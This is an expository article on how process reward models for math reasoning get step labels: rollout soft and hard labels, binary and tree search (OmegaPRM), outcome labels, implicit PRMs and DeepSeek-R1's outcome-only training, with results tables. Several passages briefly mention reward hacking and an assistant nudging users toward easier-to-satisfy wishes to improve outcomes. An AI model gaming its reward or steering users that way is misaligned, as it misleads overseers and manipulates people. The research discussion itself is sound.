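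$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a solution to the lamp problem begins with the correct step "a crate holds 2 × 2 = 4 lamps". A completer continues from there eight times and produces the answers 149, 139, 188, 149, 227, 149, 139 and 159. Three of these match the known answer, 149, so the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Mistakes later in the wrong rollouts, such as multiplying 47 by 4 incorrectly or forgetting to subtract the broken lamps, lower the soft label even though the first step is correct. Training on the soft label pulls the PRM's score for this step towards 0.375, while training on the hard label pulls it towards 1.

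Hard labels treat three successes and eight successes alike, so what matters is the chance of getting at least one. If the completer succeeds from this step with probability $q$, that chance is

$$\Pr(y_i^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-q)^N.$$

If a rollout from a partial solution reaches the right answer with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts does so is 98% for $q = 0.375$ and still 34% for $q = 0.05$. This chance passes one half when $q$ is about 0.08, so an eight-rollout hard label roughly tests whether $q$ is above 8%. More rollouts lower this threshold and can therefore add false positives.

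The evidence on whether soft or hard labels work better is mixed. *Math-Shepherd* found no substantial difference in how well the resulting PRMs ranked solutions. It used hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn them as two special tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how often a PRM classified single steps correctly, using a small test set built for the paper from MATH problems. Accuracy was 70.1% with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels.

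The MiPS team found that the answer depends on how one combines the step scores. They trained PRMs from three 7-billion-parameter models and used them to rank GSM8K solutions. With the strongest of the three, the results were:

| | Score a solution by its highest step | Score a solution by its lowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Hard labels | 78.1% | 79.2% |

The other two models showed the same pattern. Soft labels did better with the highest score and hard labels did better with the lowest, so a test that uses only one of these rules can make either kind of label look better, depending on the rule.

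Scoring a solution by its best step can make sense even though one good step does not make up for a bad one. The MiPS team's explanation is that their completer often failed even from a correct step, especially an early one with most of the work still to do. A low score is then weak evidence of a mistake, and a high score is more informative. They describe this as the completer underestimating the step's accuracy, but the count is an underestimate only if it is meant to measure whether the step is valid, rather than how useful the step is to that completer. The MiPS team therefore expect a more capable completer to give less noisy labels, though in all their experiments the generator completed its own solutions.

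### Checking the labels against people

The *Math-Shepherd* team labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared these labels with automatic ones. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard label agreed with the human label 86% of the time. With more rollouts, hard labels agreed with the human labels less often, while soft labels moved closer to them.

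They also tested the matching methods of Li and colleagues on GSM8K steps, and these did worse:

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Matching by meaning, with a small language model | 61.3% |
| Matching by meaning, with a 13-billion-parameter model | 75.6% |
| Matching by numbers | 75.0% |
| Hard rollout labels, 13-billion-parameter completer, N = 4 | 85.0% |

The fairest comparison uses a 13-billion-parameter model in both roles, and rollouts lead by more than nine points. With only 160 steps, each figure has a margin of error of five points or more, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

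The 86% probably overstates the quality of the labels that the team trained on. They produced those labels with a completer a tenth the size of the one that reached 86%, and larger completers did better in their own check. They also used eight rollouts, more than the number that gave the most accurate hard labels. More than half of the solutions were to MATH problems, which are harder than GSM8K problems and were not in the check.

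In the same check, the team trained one completer on the GSM8K training set and another on the same set without the questions behind the 160 steps. The second completer's labels were markedly worse, and the team concludes that a completer should learn the questions in advance. This limits where the method can be used, because training is easy when problems come with worked solutions, but new problems may have only answers.

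### Gains over outcome labels

*Math-Shepherd* compared its PRM with an ORM trained on the same kind of data, first using best-of-N with 256 solutions to each problem.

| Generator | Test set | Majority voting | ORM | PRM with rollout labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
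| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The PRM beat the ORM in all six cases, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH-500. The team suggest that outcome labels are nearly sufficient for GSM8K because its problems take fewer steps. The MiPS team found the same pattern with Google's PaLM 2 models. Their PRM beat an outcome-trained verifier by 0.67 points on GSM8K, where solutions averaged 4.5 steps, and by 4.16 points on MATH, where they averaged 11. It also led by 0.92 points on a set of Python programming tasks, where running the code against tests replaces comparing answers. On MATH, however, it fell slightly short of majority voting, possibly because the team had trained it from a smaller model than the one that wrote the solutions.

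The size of the reward model mattered in the Math-Shepherd tests as well. Using a small reward model to rank solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator did worse than majority voting.

In the second test, the team used the reward models to train generators by reinforcement learning. When they used the PRM, they gave a reward after each step.

| Generator | Test set | Before | After training with the ORM | After training with the PRM |
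|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

These gains could come from the step labels or from the more frequent rewards, since the two changed together. When the PRM picked among 256 solutions from the improved Mistral-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. The team thinks the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger generator, and proposes alternating between training the two.

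These models date from 2023, and none would count as strong now. The comparison between labels is still informative because the reward models differed mainly in how the team labelled their training solutions. Both kinds of label require the same human effort, a known answer for each problem, but rollout labels need far more computing. The team also report that their PRM beat one trained on PRM800K, though the two training sets differed in more than the source of their labels.

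### Finding the first error by binary search

The number of rollouts grows quickly when every step needs a label. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the number for one problem as M × N × K, where M is the number of solutions, N the number of rollouts per step and K the number of steps per solution. With eight rollouts per step, thirty solutions of ten steps each would need 2,400 rollouts.

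Most of these rollouts are unnecessary if the aim is only to find the first error, which is also where PRM800K's labelers stopped. Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind find it by binary search in an algorithm called OmegaPRM. They start with a wrong solution and run rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout reaches the right answer, they treat the first half as correct and look for the error in the second half. If none does, they look in the first half. They repeat this on the remaining half until it is short enough to count as a single step.

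Take an eight-step solution whose first error is in step 7:

- After step 4, two of eight rollouts succeed, so the search moves to steps 5 to 8.
- After step 6, four of eight succeed, so the error is in step 7 or 8.
- After step 7, none succeeds, so step 7 is the first error.

This takes 24 rollouts, while checking each of the first seven steps would take 56. In general, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the savings are larger for longer solutions.

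Binary search relies on the strong assumption that, if the first error is in step $e$, at least one rollout succeeds from every step before $e$ and none succeeds from step $e$ or any later step. Luo and colleagues state this as an assumption that there are no false positives or negatives.

The assumption can fail in both directions. Suppose that the error is in step 3, but one of the eight rollouts from step 4 corrects it and reaches the right answer. The search then moves to the second half and never checks step 3, so the faulty step counts as correct. Or suppose that step 4 is correct, but the rest of the problem is hard and the completer succeeds from there only 10% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%, and the search looks for an error in the first four steps, even though all of them are correct. Checking every step would produce the same wrong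 result at step 4 but would still measure the other steps separately, whereas a binary search also uses that result to label steps it never checks.

To reduce such failures, Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each of the 12,000 training problems 32 times. They dropped the problems it never solved, where correct steps look wrong, and those it always solved, where it can recover from a wrong step. Because this filter works on whole problems, it cannot catch a single difficult step in a problem of medium difficulty.

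OmegaPRM also lets any run of consecutive tokens count as a step, instead of splitting solutions at line breaks. Its search is designed to divide each solution into about 16 pieces, and it stops when a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. A label can therefore apply to text that begins or ends in the middle of a thought, which would be awkward for a human labeler but makes no difference to a completer.

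### A tree that reuses rollouts

A binary search produces many rollouts and uses each in only one count. Each wrong rollout is also a solution with a first error, and it starts from a partial solution that the algorithm has already checked. OmegaPRM keeps the rollouts in a tree whose root is the problem. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch adds one or more steps. Every node stores its rollouts and the fraction of them that succeeded, written $\text{MC}(s)$ for node $s$.

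The algorithm then repeatedly selects a stored rollout, runs a binary search to find its first error, and updates the tree with the new nodes, rollouts and success rates. It stops after 100 searches per problem or when it runs out of candidates.

The selection rule favours rollouts that went wrong where the model usually succeeds. A rollout $r$ from node $s$ gets the score

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L},$$

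where $\text{len}(r)$ is the length of the rollout in tokens. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A wrong 500-token rollout scores about 0.83 if seven of the eight rollouts from its node succeeded, and about 0.49 if only one did. The second factor lowers the score of long rollouts. The algorithm also adds a bonus for nodes that it has rarely visited, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same part of the tree.

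The first factor serves the same purpose as OpenAI's selection of convincing wrong answers for PRM800K, but it requires only the success rates in the tree, not a previously trained PRM.

With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 200,000 labels by checking every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM. They trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels. Labels from the same search tree share a problem and often their opening steps, so the 15 million labels contain less than 75 times as much information as the 200,000.

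They then tested the PRM with a weighted majority vote, which counts solutions with higher scores more. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 51% for a single solution by Google's Gemini Pro to 69.4% for a weighted vote over 64. Most of this increase came from voting, because an unweighted vote reached 67.2%. The PRM added 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 problems. A PRM trained on labels from checking every step added nothing. With a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, the unweighted vote got 54.7%, the PRM with step-by-step labels 55.2% and the OmegaPRM version 58.2%. The tree search helped with both generators, but by a small amount in a single experiment.

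Other groups have since applied binary search and tree search to mathematics problems that include images. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) used binary search to label about 553,000 wrong solutions. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale.

### Spending rollouts where they tell the most

Binary search starts in the middle of a solution, although the first error is often elsewhere. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, located the first errors in 22,000 wrong solutions and found that they tend to come early on hard problems and late on easy ones. Their search therefore starts a quarter of the way through a solution on the hardest problems and three quarters of the way through on the easiest. They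 also vary the number of rollouts, starting at 16 and adding more until at least ten attempts from the problem alone have succeeded. These changes reduce the computation by 64% compared with checking the steps in order.

Sun and colleagues also changed the label. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and mark the step as correct if the ratio is above 0.5. (They weight each rollout by the probability the completer assigned to it, but the example here uses simple counts.) Suppose, as before, that three of eight rollouts from a step succeed. If the completer solves 90% of its attempts from the bare problem, the ratio is 0.375/0.9 ≈ 0.42, and the step counts as an error. If it solves only 30%, the ratio is 1.25, and the step counts as correct. The ordinary hard label is 1 in both cases, even though the solution has become much less promising in the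 first.

A PRM can also help choose which steps to check with rollouts. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the step with the largest drop in PRM score as the likely first error, and runs rollouts only from that step and the one before it. If the scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.25, it checks steps 2 and 3. If some rollouts succeed after step 2 and none succeed after step 3, it keeps the PRM's guess. Otherwise it corrects the label that disagrees with the rollouts. In tests with a half-billion-parameter model, this took two to three times less compute than checking every step. However, if the PRM's guess is several steps off, the correction moves the label by only one step.

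None of these methods accounts for the uncertainty in the count at each step. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works for small samples, runs from 0.14 to 0.69. If none succeeds, it runs from 0 to 0.32.

Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *FROM STATIC TO DYNAMIC*, use this interval to decide how many rollouts a step needs. Their method, Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, begins with six rollouts. It sorts them into three groups by length and by the completer's confidence in its text, assuming that similar rollouts reflect similar approaches to the problem. It then computes the interval for each group and adds rollouts to the group with the widest one, repeating until the estimate is precise enough or the step has used 32 rollouts. The soft label is the fraction of all rollouts that succeeded.

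In their data, steps with an estimated value between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. The extra rollouts make the uncertainty more even across steps but do not remove it. Ten successes in 20 rollouts give an interval from 0.30 to 0.70, and zero successes in seven give one from 0 to 0.35, which is nearly as wide.

This way of dividing the rollouts suits soft labels, which Ma and colleagues use, better than hard ones. If the true value of a step is 0.1, the first six rollouts all fail 53% of the time. A soft label of 0 is then off by only 0.1, but a hard label of 0 marks the step as an error. Hard labels therefore most need extra rollouts when none has succeeded yet.

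It is hard to tell how much adaptive sampling improves the resulting PRM. Ma and colleagues report that their training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, which they also test on, so those scores may be too high. The olympiad-level sets are a cleaner test. When used to choose among solutions from GLM-4-9B, an open model, their PRM got 17.8% on Omni-MATH and 19.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 15.5% and 19.6% for a publicly available Math-Shepherd PRM. The two PRMs also started from different base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the older Mistral-7B respectively, and that alone could explain the difference on Omni-MATH.

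## Labels from final answers alone

An outcome label needs no rollouts, since it depends only on the solution's own final answer. Some researchers argue that outcome labels are enough, because a reward model trained on many of them can learn which steps are good without step labels.

### Copying the outcome to every step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to make a prediction after every step, using the outcome of the whole solution as the label for each step. The loss is the ordinary PRM loss, with that outcome in place of each step's own label. Lightman and colleagues followed Cobbe and colleagues in using the outcome as the label for every token.

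Many of these labels are wrong as judgments of single steps. For example, the lamp solution that adds the broken lamps and gets 227 is labeled 0 at all three steps, although only the last is a mistake. Other solutions in the training set begin with the same two steps but then subtract the broken lamps and reach 149, so their first two steps are labeled 1. If a fraction $q$ of the solutions that pass through a step end with the right answer, the average loss at that step is lowest when its score is $q$, just as with a fractional label. The ideal score is therefore the step's value for the generator. Each solution acts as a single rollout from each of its own steps. A label from one rollout is very noisy, but the noise averages out if the reward model is trained on enough similar steps.

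Uesato and colleagues suggest another mechanism, which would make the scores better reflect whether the steps are valid. A reward model could predict the outcome by working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer, but learning to recognize whether the written steps are correct may be easier.

### Right answers and sound reasoning on GSM8K

To see what their ORM had learned, Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with human labels on 913 steps from 162 solutions. Although the ORM had been trained on outcome labels, its predictions agreed with the human labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time.

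Any reasonably accurate predictor would show some of this gap. If a solution starts correctly but later goes wrong, the first step's human label is 1 and its outcome label is 0, and the ORM scores that step before the mistake appears. The last step is a better test because the solution is complete, so the two labels differ only if the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. The ORM still agreed more with the human labels there, which suggests that it had learned to give flawed reasoning lower scores even when its training labels were positive. However, this comparison depends on the few solutions among the 162 that had right answers but flawed reasoning.

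The team also compared ways of training a 70-billion-parameter generator. One version imitated the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Another saw only five of those solutions, as examples in its prompt. Over several rounds, it wrote its own solutions and trained on the ones with correct final answers. In a variant, the team trained it on the solutions that an ORM scored highest instead. For each test problem, the generator wrote 96 solutions, and the team chose among them by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

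| Generator trained on | Vote | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Weighted by PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Weighted by ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Weighted by ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
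| Its own solutions with high ORM scores | Weighted by ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The kind of supervision made little difference to final-answer accuracy. Without a reward model, the generator that learned from final answers did only 1.2 points worse than the one that imitated people, although it needed one to four tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. The PRM and the ORM were 0.7 points apart. But Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM. Because the PRM had also learned from outcome labels, the result shows only that adding a small number of human labels to them made little difference.

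Reasoning errors differed much more. Among solutions with right answers, training directly on final answers, which produced the face-mask solution, left flawed reasoning in 19.8%, compared with 11.4% after imitation. Using the ORM to choose solutions lowered these figures to 12.4% and 4.4%. Training on solutions that the ORM scored highly brought the rate down to 5.5%, and Uesato and colleagues think this worked because the ORM had learned to imitate human judgments of the steps.

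That last improvement is less certain than it looks, because each figure averages the judgments of two raters who often disagreed. Before the change, at least one rater found a mistake in 22.8% of the solutions, and both did in 2.1%. Afterwards, the figures were 8.4% and 2.6%, so there was no improvement if we count only solutions in which both raters found a mistake. The difference between the first two rows of the table is more certain, since it appears under both ways of counting.

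Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from these results. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the outcome is good evidence about the steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for example when an assistant nudges its users towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. The finding may also depend on how hard it is for the reward model to compute the answer without the written steps. If the model could do this easily, it would rely less on checking them.

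### OpenAI's comparison on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, with models built from GPT-4 and far more human labels. They trained the PRM on PRM800K and the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions to each problem. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew as the number of candidate solutions increased. It led on both easy and hard problems. On the easiest fifth of problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more candidates, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly.

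The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent exams that the models could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the results were:

| Exam | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

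The ORM beat majority voting only on the competition problems, which are closest to MATH.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the ORM's training set was more than ten times larger than the PRM's and shared no solutions with it. OpenAI had also selected many convincing wrong answers for PRM800K, which may have made its solutions more instructive. Training the ORM on the same solutions would not have been a fair comparison either, because so few of them have right answers. OpenAI tried balancing the set with randomly sampled solutions, but this did not improve the ORM. Final-answer checking also gives a positive label to any solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and this alone could hurt an ORM.

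To separate these effects, the team ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM stood in for the human labelers. A small generator wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and the team trained three small reward models on exactly the same solutions:

- The first learned from step labels. The large PRM marked each step up to the first bad one, which it defined as a step with more than a 20% chance of being negative.
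- The second learned from one label per solution, also from the large PRM. A solution counted as correct if the large PRM found no bad step in it.
- The third learned from ordinary outcome labels, based on the final answer.

The model trained on step labels chose better solutions from pools of 500 than the other two models did, at every training set size. The model trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second and clearly beat the one trained on ordinary outcome labels. Its advantage over that model comes mainly from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The model trained on step labels did better still, although its labels came from the same PRM and added only the location of the first error.

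This is the best-controlled evidence that step labels help, but all the labels on the small models' solutions came from a larger PRM rather than from people. A PRM applies its criteria more consistently than a group of people does, and a smaller model of similar design may find its judgments unusually easy to learn. The experiment therefore shows how much consistent step labels can help, and noisier labels might help less.

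Lightman and colleagues think that the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference. Lightman and colleagues also got similar performance from a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels. The numbers fit this explanation, since the DeepMind ORM learned from about 680,000 outcomes (96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems), over 400 times the number of solutions that people had labelled for the PRM. The two studies also used different problem sets, so the difficulty of MATH may account for part of the difference between their results.

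### Finding the mistake from the outcome

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to the precision of step labels. With these labels, the PRM does not have to solve *credit assignment*, which means working out which part of a solution caused its outcome. For the 16-step solution about 20! in the PRM800K record, an outcome label gives every step a 0, including the ten correct steps after the error. The ORM can learn that those ten steps are correct only if other solutions contain similar steps and reach the right answer.

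On an easy problem, many solutions reach the correct final answer and get a positive label. If 90% of solutions succeed after a correct step and 20% after a wrong one, a few dozen examples show which step is better. On a hard problem, the figures might be 2% and 0%. Out of 100 solutions that pass through the correct step, about two get a positive label, so their labels look almost the same as those after the wrong step.

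If a generator fails on 99% of its attempts at a problem, one more negative outcome label carries $-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.014$ bits of information. The position of the first error in a ten-step solution can carry up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. This difference is consistent with the results in *Math-Shepherd* and MiPS, where the PRM's lead over outcome labels was larger on MATH than on GSM8K.

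More outcome labels can partly make up for this, and they are easy to collect when a program can check the answers. But the labels have to include some successes. If the generator never solves a problem, every step of every solution gets a 0, and the reward model cannot learn which steps were good.

### Step scores from a ratio of probabilities

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, extract step scores from outcome labels in a different way. They start with two copies of a language model. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, and training changes the other copy, $\pi_\theta$. The reward for a whole solution $y$ is

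$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant, 0.05 in their experiments. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. In the simplest version, training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that this reward predicts whether the final answer is right, using the same cross-entropy loss as an ORM.

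A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the successive steps. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term per step, and each term can serve as that step's score:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, $x$ is the problem, $s_t$ is step $t$ and $s_{<t}$ is everything before it. For the lamp solution that ends in 227, suppose training has doubled the probability of the first step, left that of the second unchanged and divided that of the third by ten. With $\beta = 0.05$, the scores are $0.05 \log 2 \approx 0.035$, 0 and $0.05 \log 0.1 \approx -0.115$. The third step, which contains the mistake, gets the lowest score even though nobody labelled it.

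Yuan and colleagues call the result an *implicit PRM* and prove what its running total means. Let $q_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, s_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\Big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model could finish the solution. The proof is short. By definition, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the finished solution. It equals the ratio for the part written so far, times the ratio for the continuation $c$. The average of the ratio for the continuation is

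$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c) = 1.$$

This leaves the ratio for the part written so far, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

The running total therefore resembles a soft label from an unlimited number of rollouts, except that it averages the model's own rewards instead of checking answers, and gives high rewards extra weight. If the rewards are held fixed, the total approaches their plain average as $\beta$ grows, which is what soft labels estimate, and their maximum as $\beta$ shrinks toward 0, which corresponds to hard labels. The score of a single step, $r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$, measures how much the step changed the solution's prospects, so a correct step that leaves them unchanged scores about 0.

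Yuan and colleagues argue that $q_t$ can estimate value more accurately than either kind of rollout label, because soft labels tend to be too low and hard labels too high. The proof does not establish this, because the formula holds for any pair of language models, even if neither was trained on outcome labels. The formula guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the rewards for whole solutions, but if those rewards are wrong, the step scores will be wrong too.

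Whether the method works is therefore an experimental question. The team collected eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labelled them by final answer. They trained implicit PRMs with several objectives and also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd-style rollout labels from the same data. They then ranked solutions to MATH-500 from three generators by their lowest-scoring step. Averaged over the generators and pools of 4, 16 and 64 solutions, the results were:

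| Reward model | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions (DPO) | 50.4% |
| Implicit PRM, trained with cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| PRM with rollout labels | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training | 45.8% |
| Implicit PRM, trained with an objective called KTO | 45.7% |

The best implicit PRM beat the rollout labels by 2.6 points, but the cross-entropy version, which is the closest to an ordinary ORM, beat them by only 0.6 and did not beat majority voting on its own. The untrained model, which scored steps by the probability it assigned them, was only 4.6 points behind the best implicit PRM. The strongest argument for the method is that collecting the rollout labels and training on them took about 39 times as much computing as the cross-entropy version.

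Yuan and colleagues also trained the best implicit PRM further on the rollout labels, but its average barely changed, from 50.4% to 50.1%. They caution against concluding that step labels are useless, since the rollout labels were noisy and a better training method might have made better use of them. They did not try human labels. Best-of-N results also cannot show whether the lowest-scoring step in a wrong solution is the actual mistake.

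Several other methods infer step scores from weaker signals. The survey by Zheng and colleagues lists FreePRM, which gives steps provisional labels based on the outcome. All of these methods have difficulty because they must use a single outcome to score hundreds of tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which token-level implicit rewards fit their training data as well as explicit PRMs do but often generalize poorly.

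### Reading the generator's internal states

Unlike the reward models above, which read a solution's text, the one in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the generator computes internally for each token. It takes the hidden state at the end of each step, processes the sequence with a small network of about 2 million parameters, and averages the result into one score for the whole solution. It learns from outcome labels alone, through a loss that pushes the score of every solution with a right answer above the scores of all solutions to the same problem with wrong answers.

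Li and Zhu tested it by using it to pick one of eight solutions from Qwen3 models of four sizes, on four sets of mathematics problems. It matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and problem set. On GSM8K, it did nearly as well as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM with about 3,500 times as many parameters. The larger model did better on the harder sets, especially on AIME competition problems.

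With the smallest generator on GSM8K, the model reached 86.3% using the hidden state after each step and 86.1% using only the last one, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A version that used the text instead of hidden states reached 82.2%. Outcome labels were therefore enough to rank solutions well on easy problems, but the model gives one score per solution, so it cannot identify which step is wrong.

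### Training generators on outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for a reward model, because of reward hacking and because the generator keeps changing. Human labellers cannot easily keep up with these changes, but a program can label each new solution by checking its final answer. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) uses such outcome labels in a method called PRIME. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the generator writes a batch of solutions and the program checks their answers. PRIME then updates an implicit PRM on these outcomes, and rewards the generator with a combination of the implicit PRM's token scores and the outcomes.

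Cui and colleagues report that PRIME brought an average improvement of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks over its starting point, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that they had first trained on worked examples. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports that PRIME raised the average score on six benchmarks from 23.3 to 36.0. Both gains are measured against the starting model, so they include whatever reinforcement learning on outcomes alone would have achieved. The 2026 paper argues that the quality of PRIME's token scores is limited by what the reward model learns during the run. It proposes a competing method that takes token scores from a PRM already trained to judge whether steps are correct.

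*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an even simpler approach that uses no reward model for reasoning tasks. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek says it avoided both ORMs and PRMs because reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. The company had tried PRMs early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Better human labels might help with judging steps, but they would not remove the risk of reward hacking, since the generator would still train against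 a reward model that only approximates those labels.

DeepSeek's result shows that a generator can become much better at mathematics without step labels, but not that its reasoning is sound whenever its answer is right. Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers alone led to more unsound reasoning behind correct answers. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained so that the model could find approaches that people would not have shown it. One result was text that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

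## Why a step that can still reach the right answer may be wrong

A rollout label estimates a step's value, the chance that a model continuing from that step reaches the right answer. Most researchers who use these labels want a PRM that recognizes mistakes, so they treat value as a stand-in for correctness. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues object that a step's value depends on which model continues from it, but its correctness does not. Others reply that for some purposes a reward model should measure a step's effect on success.

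### The face-mask solution under three kinds of label

The face-mask solution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* separates the two ideas cleanly. The question was how many masks a man uses every two days. Lightly tidied, the model's solution is:

1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. He "goes out 6 face masks every day", and since "there are 2 days in a day", that makes 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
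3. The final answer is 12.

The answer is right and the second step is nonsense. The labels would come out as follows, assuming a completer that can do the arithmetic:

| Step | Human label (DeepMind's rule) | Hard rollout label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Incorrect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Incorrect, because it follows a mistake | 1 | 1 |

A PRM800K labeler would also reject step 2, then stop and leave step 3 without a label.

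Step 2 counts as a major mistake under DeepMind's rule only because it states something false. No part of it has to be undone, since 12 is the number the problem asks for. If the rule had covered only steps that must be undone, the human labels would have matched the rollout labels here.

Reaching the right answer after step 2 is easy, because the text already gives the number of masks for two days and the completer only has to repeat it. Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed after step 1 and all eight succeed after step 2. The soft label then rises from 0.875 to 1, so the nonsensical step scores higher than the sound one before it. More rollouts or a better completer would not change this, because the value after step 2 really is close to 1. The label measures that value accurately but is still wrong about the step.

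### Wrong steps that pass and right steps that fail

The completer has nothing to repair in the face-mask solution, but usually a wrong step leads to a wrong answer if the completer builds on it. The label then depends on whether the completer corrects the error. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds that 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A completer can still reach 40 from the wrong step if it checks whether 481 is prime. A PRM that the team had trained on hard rollout labels gave the claim that 481 is prime a score of 88.9 out of 100.

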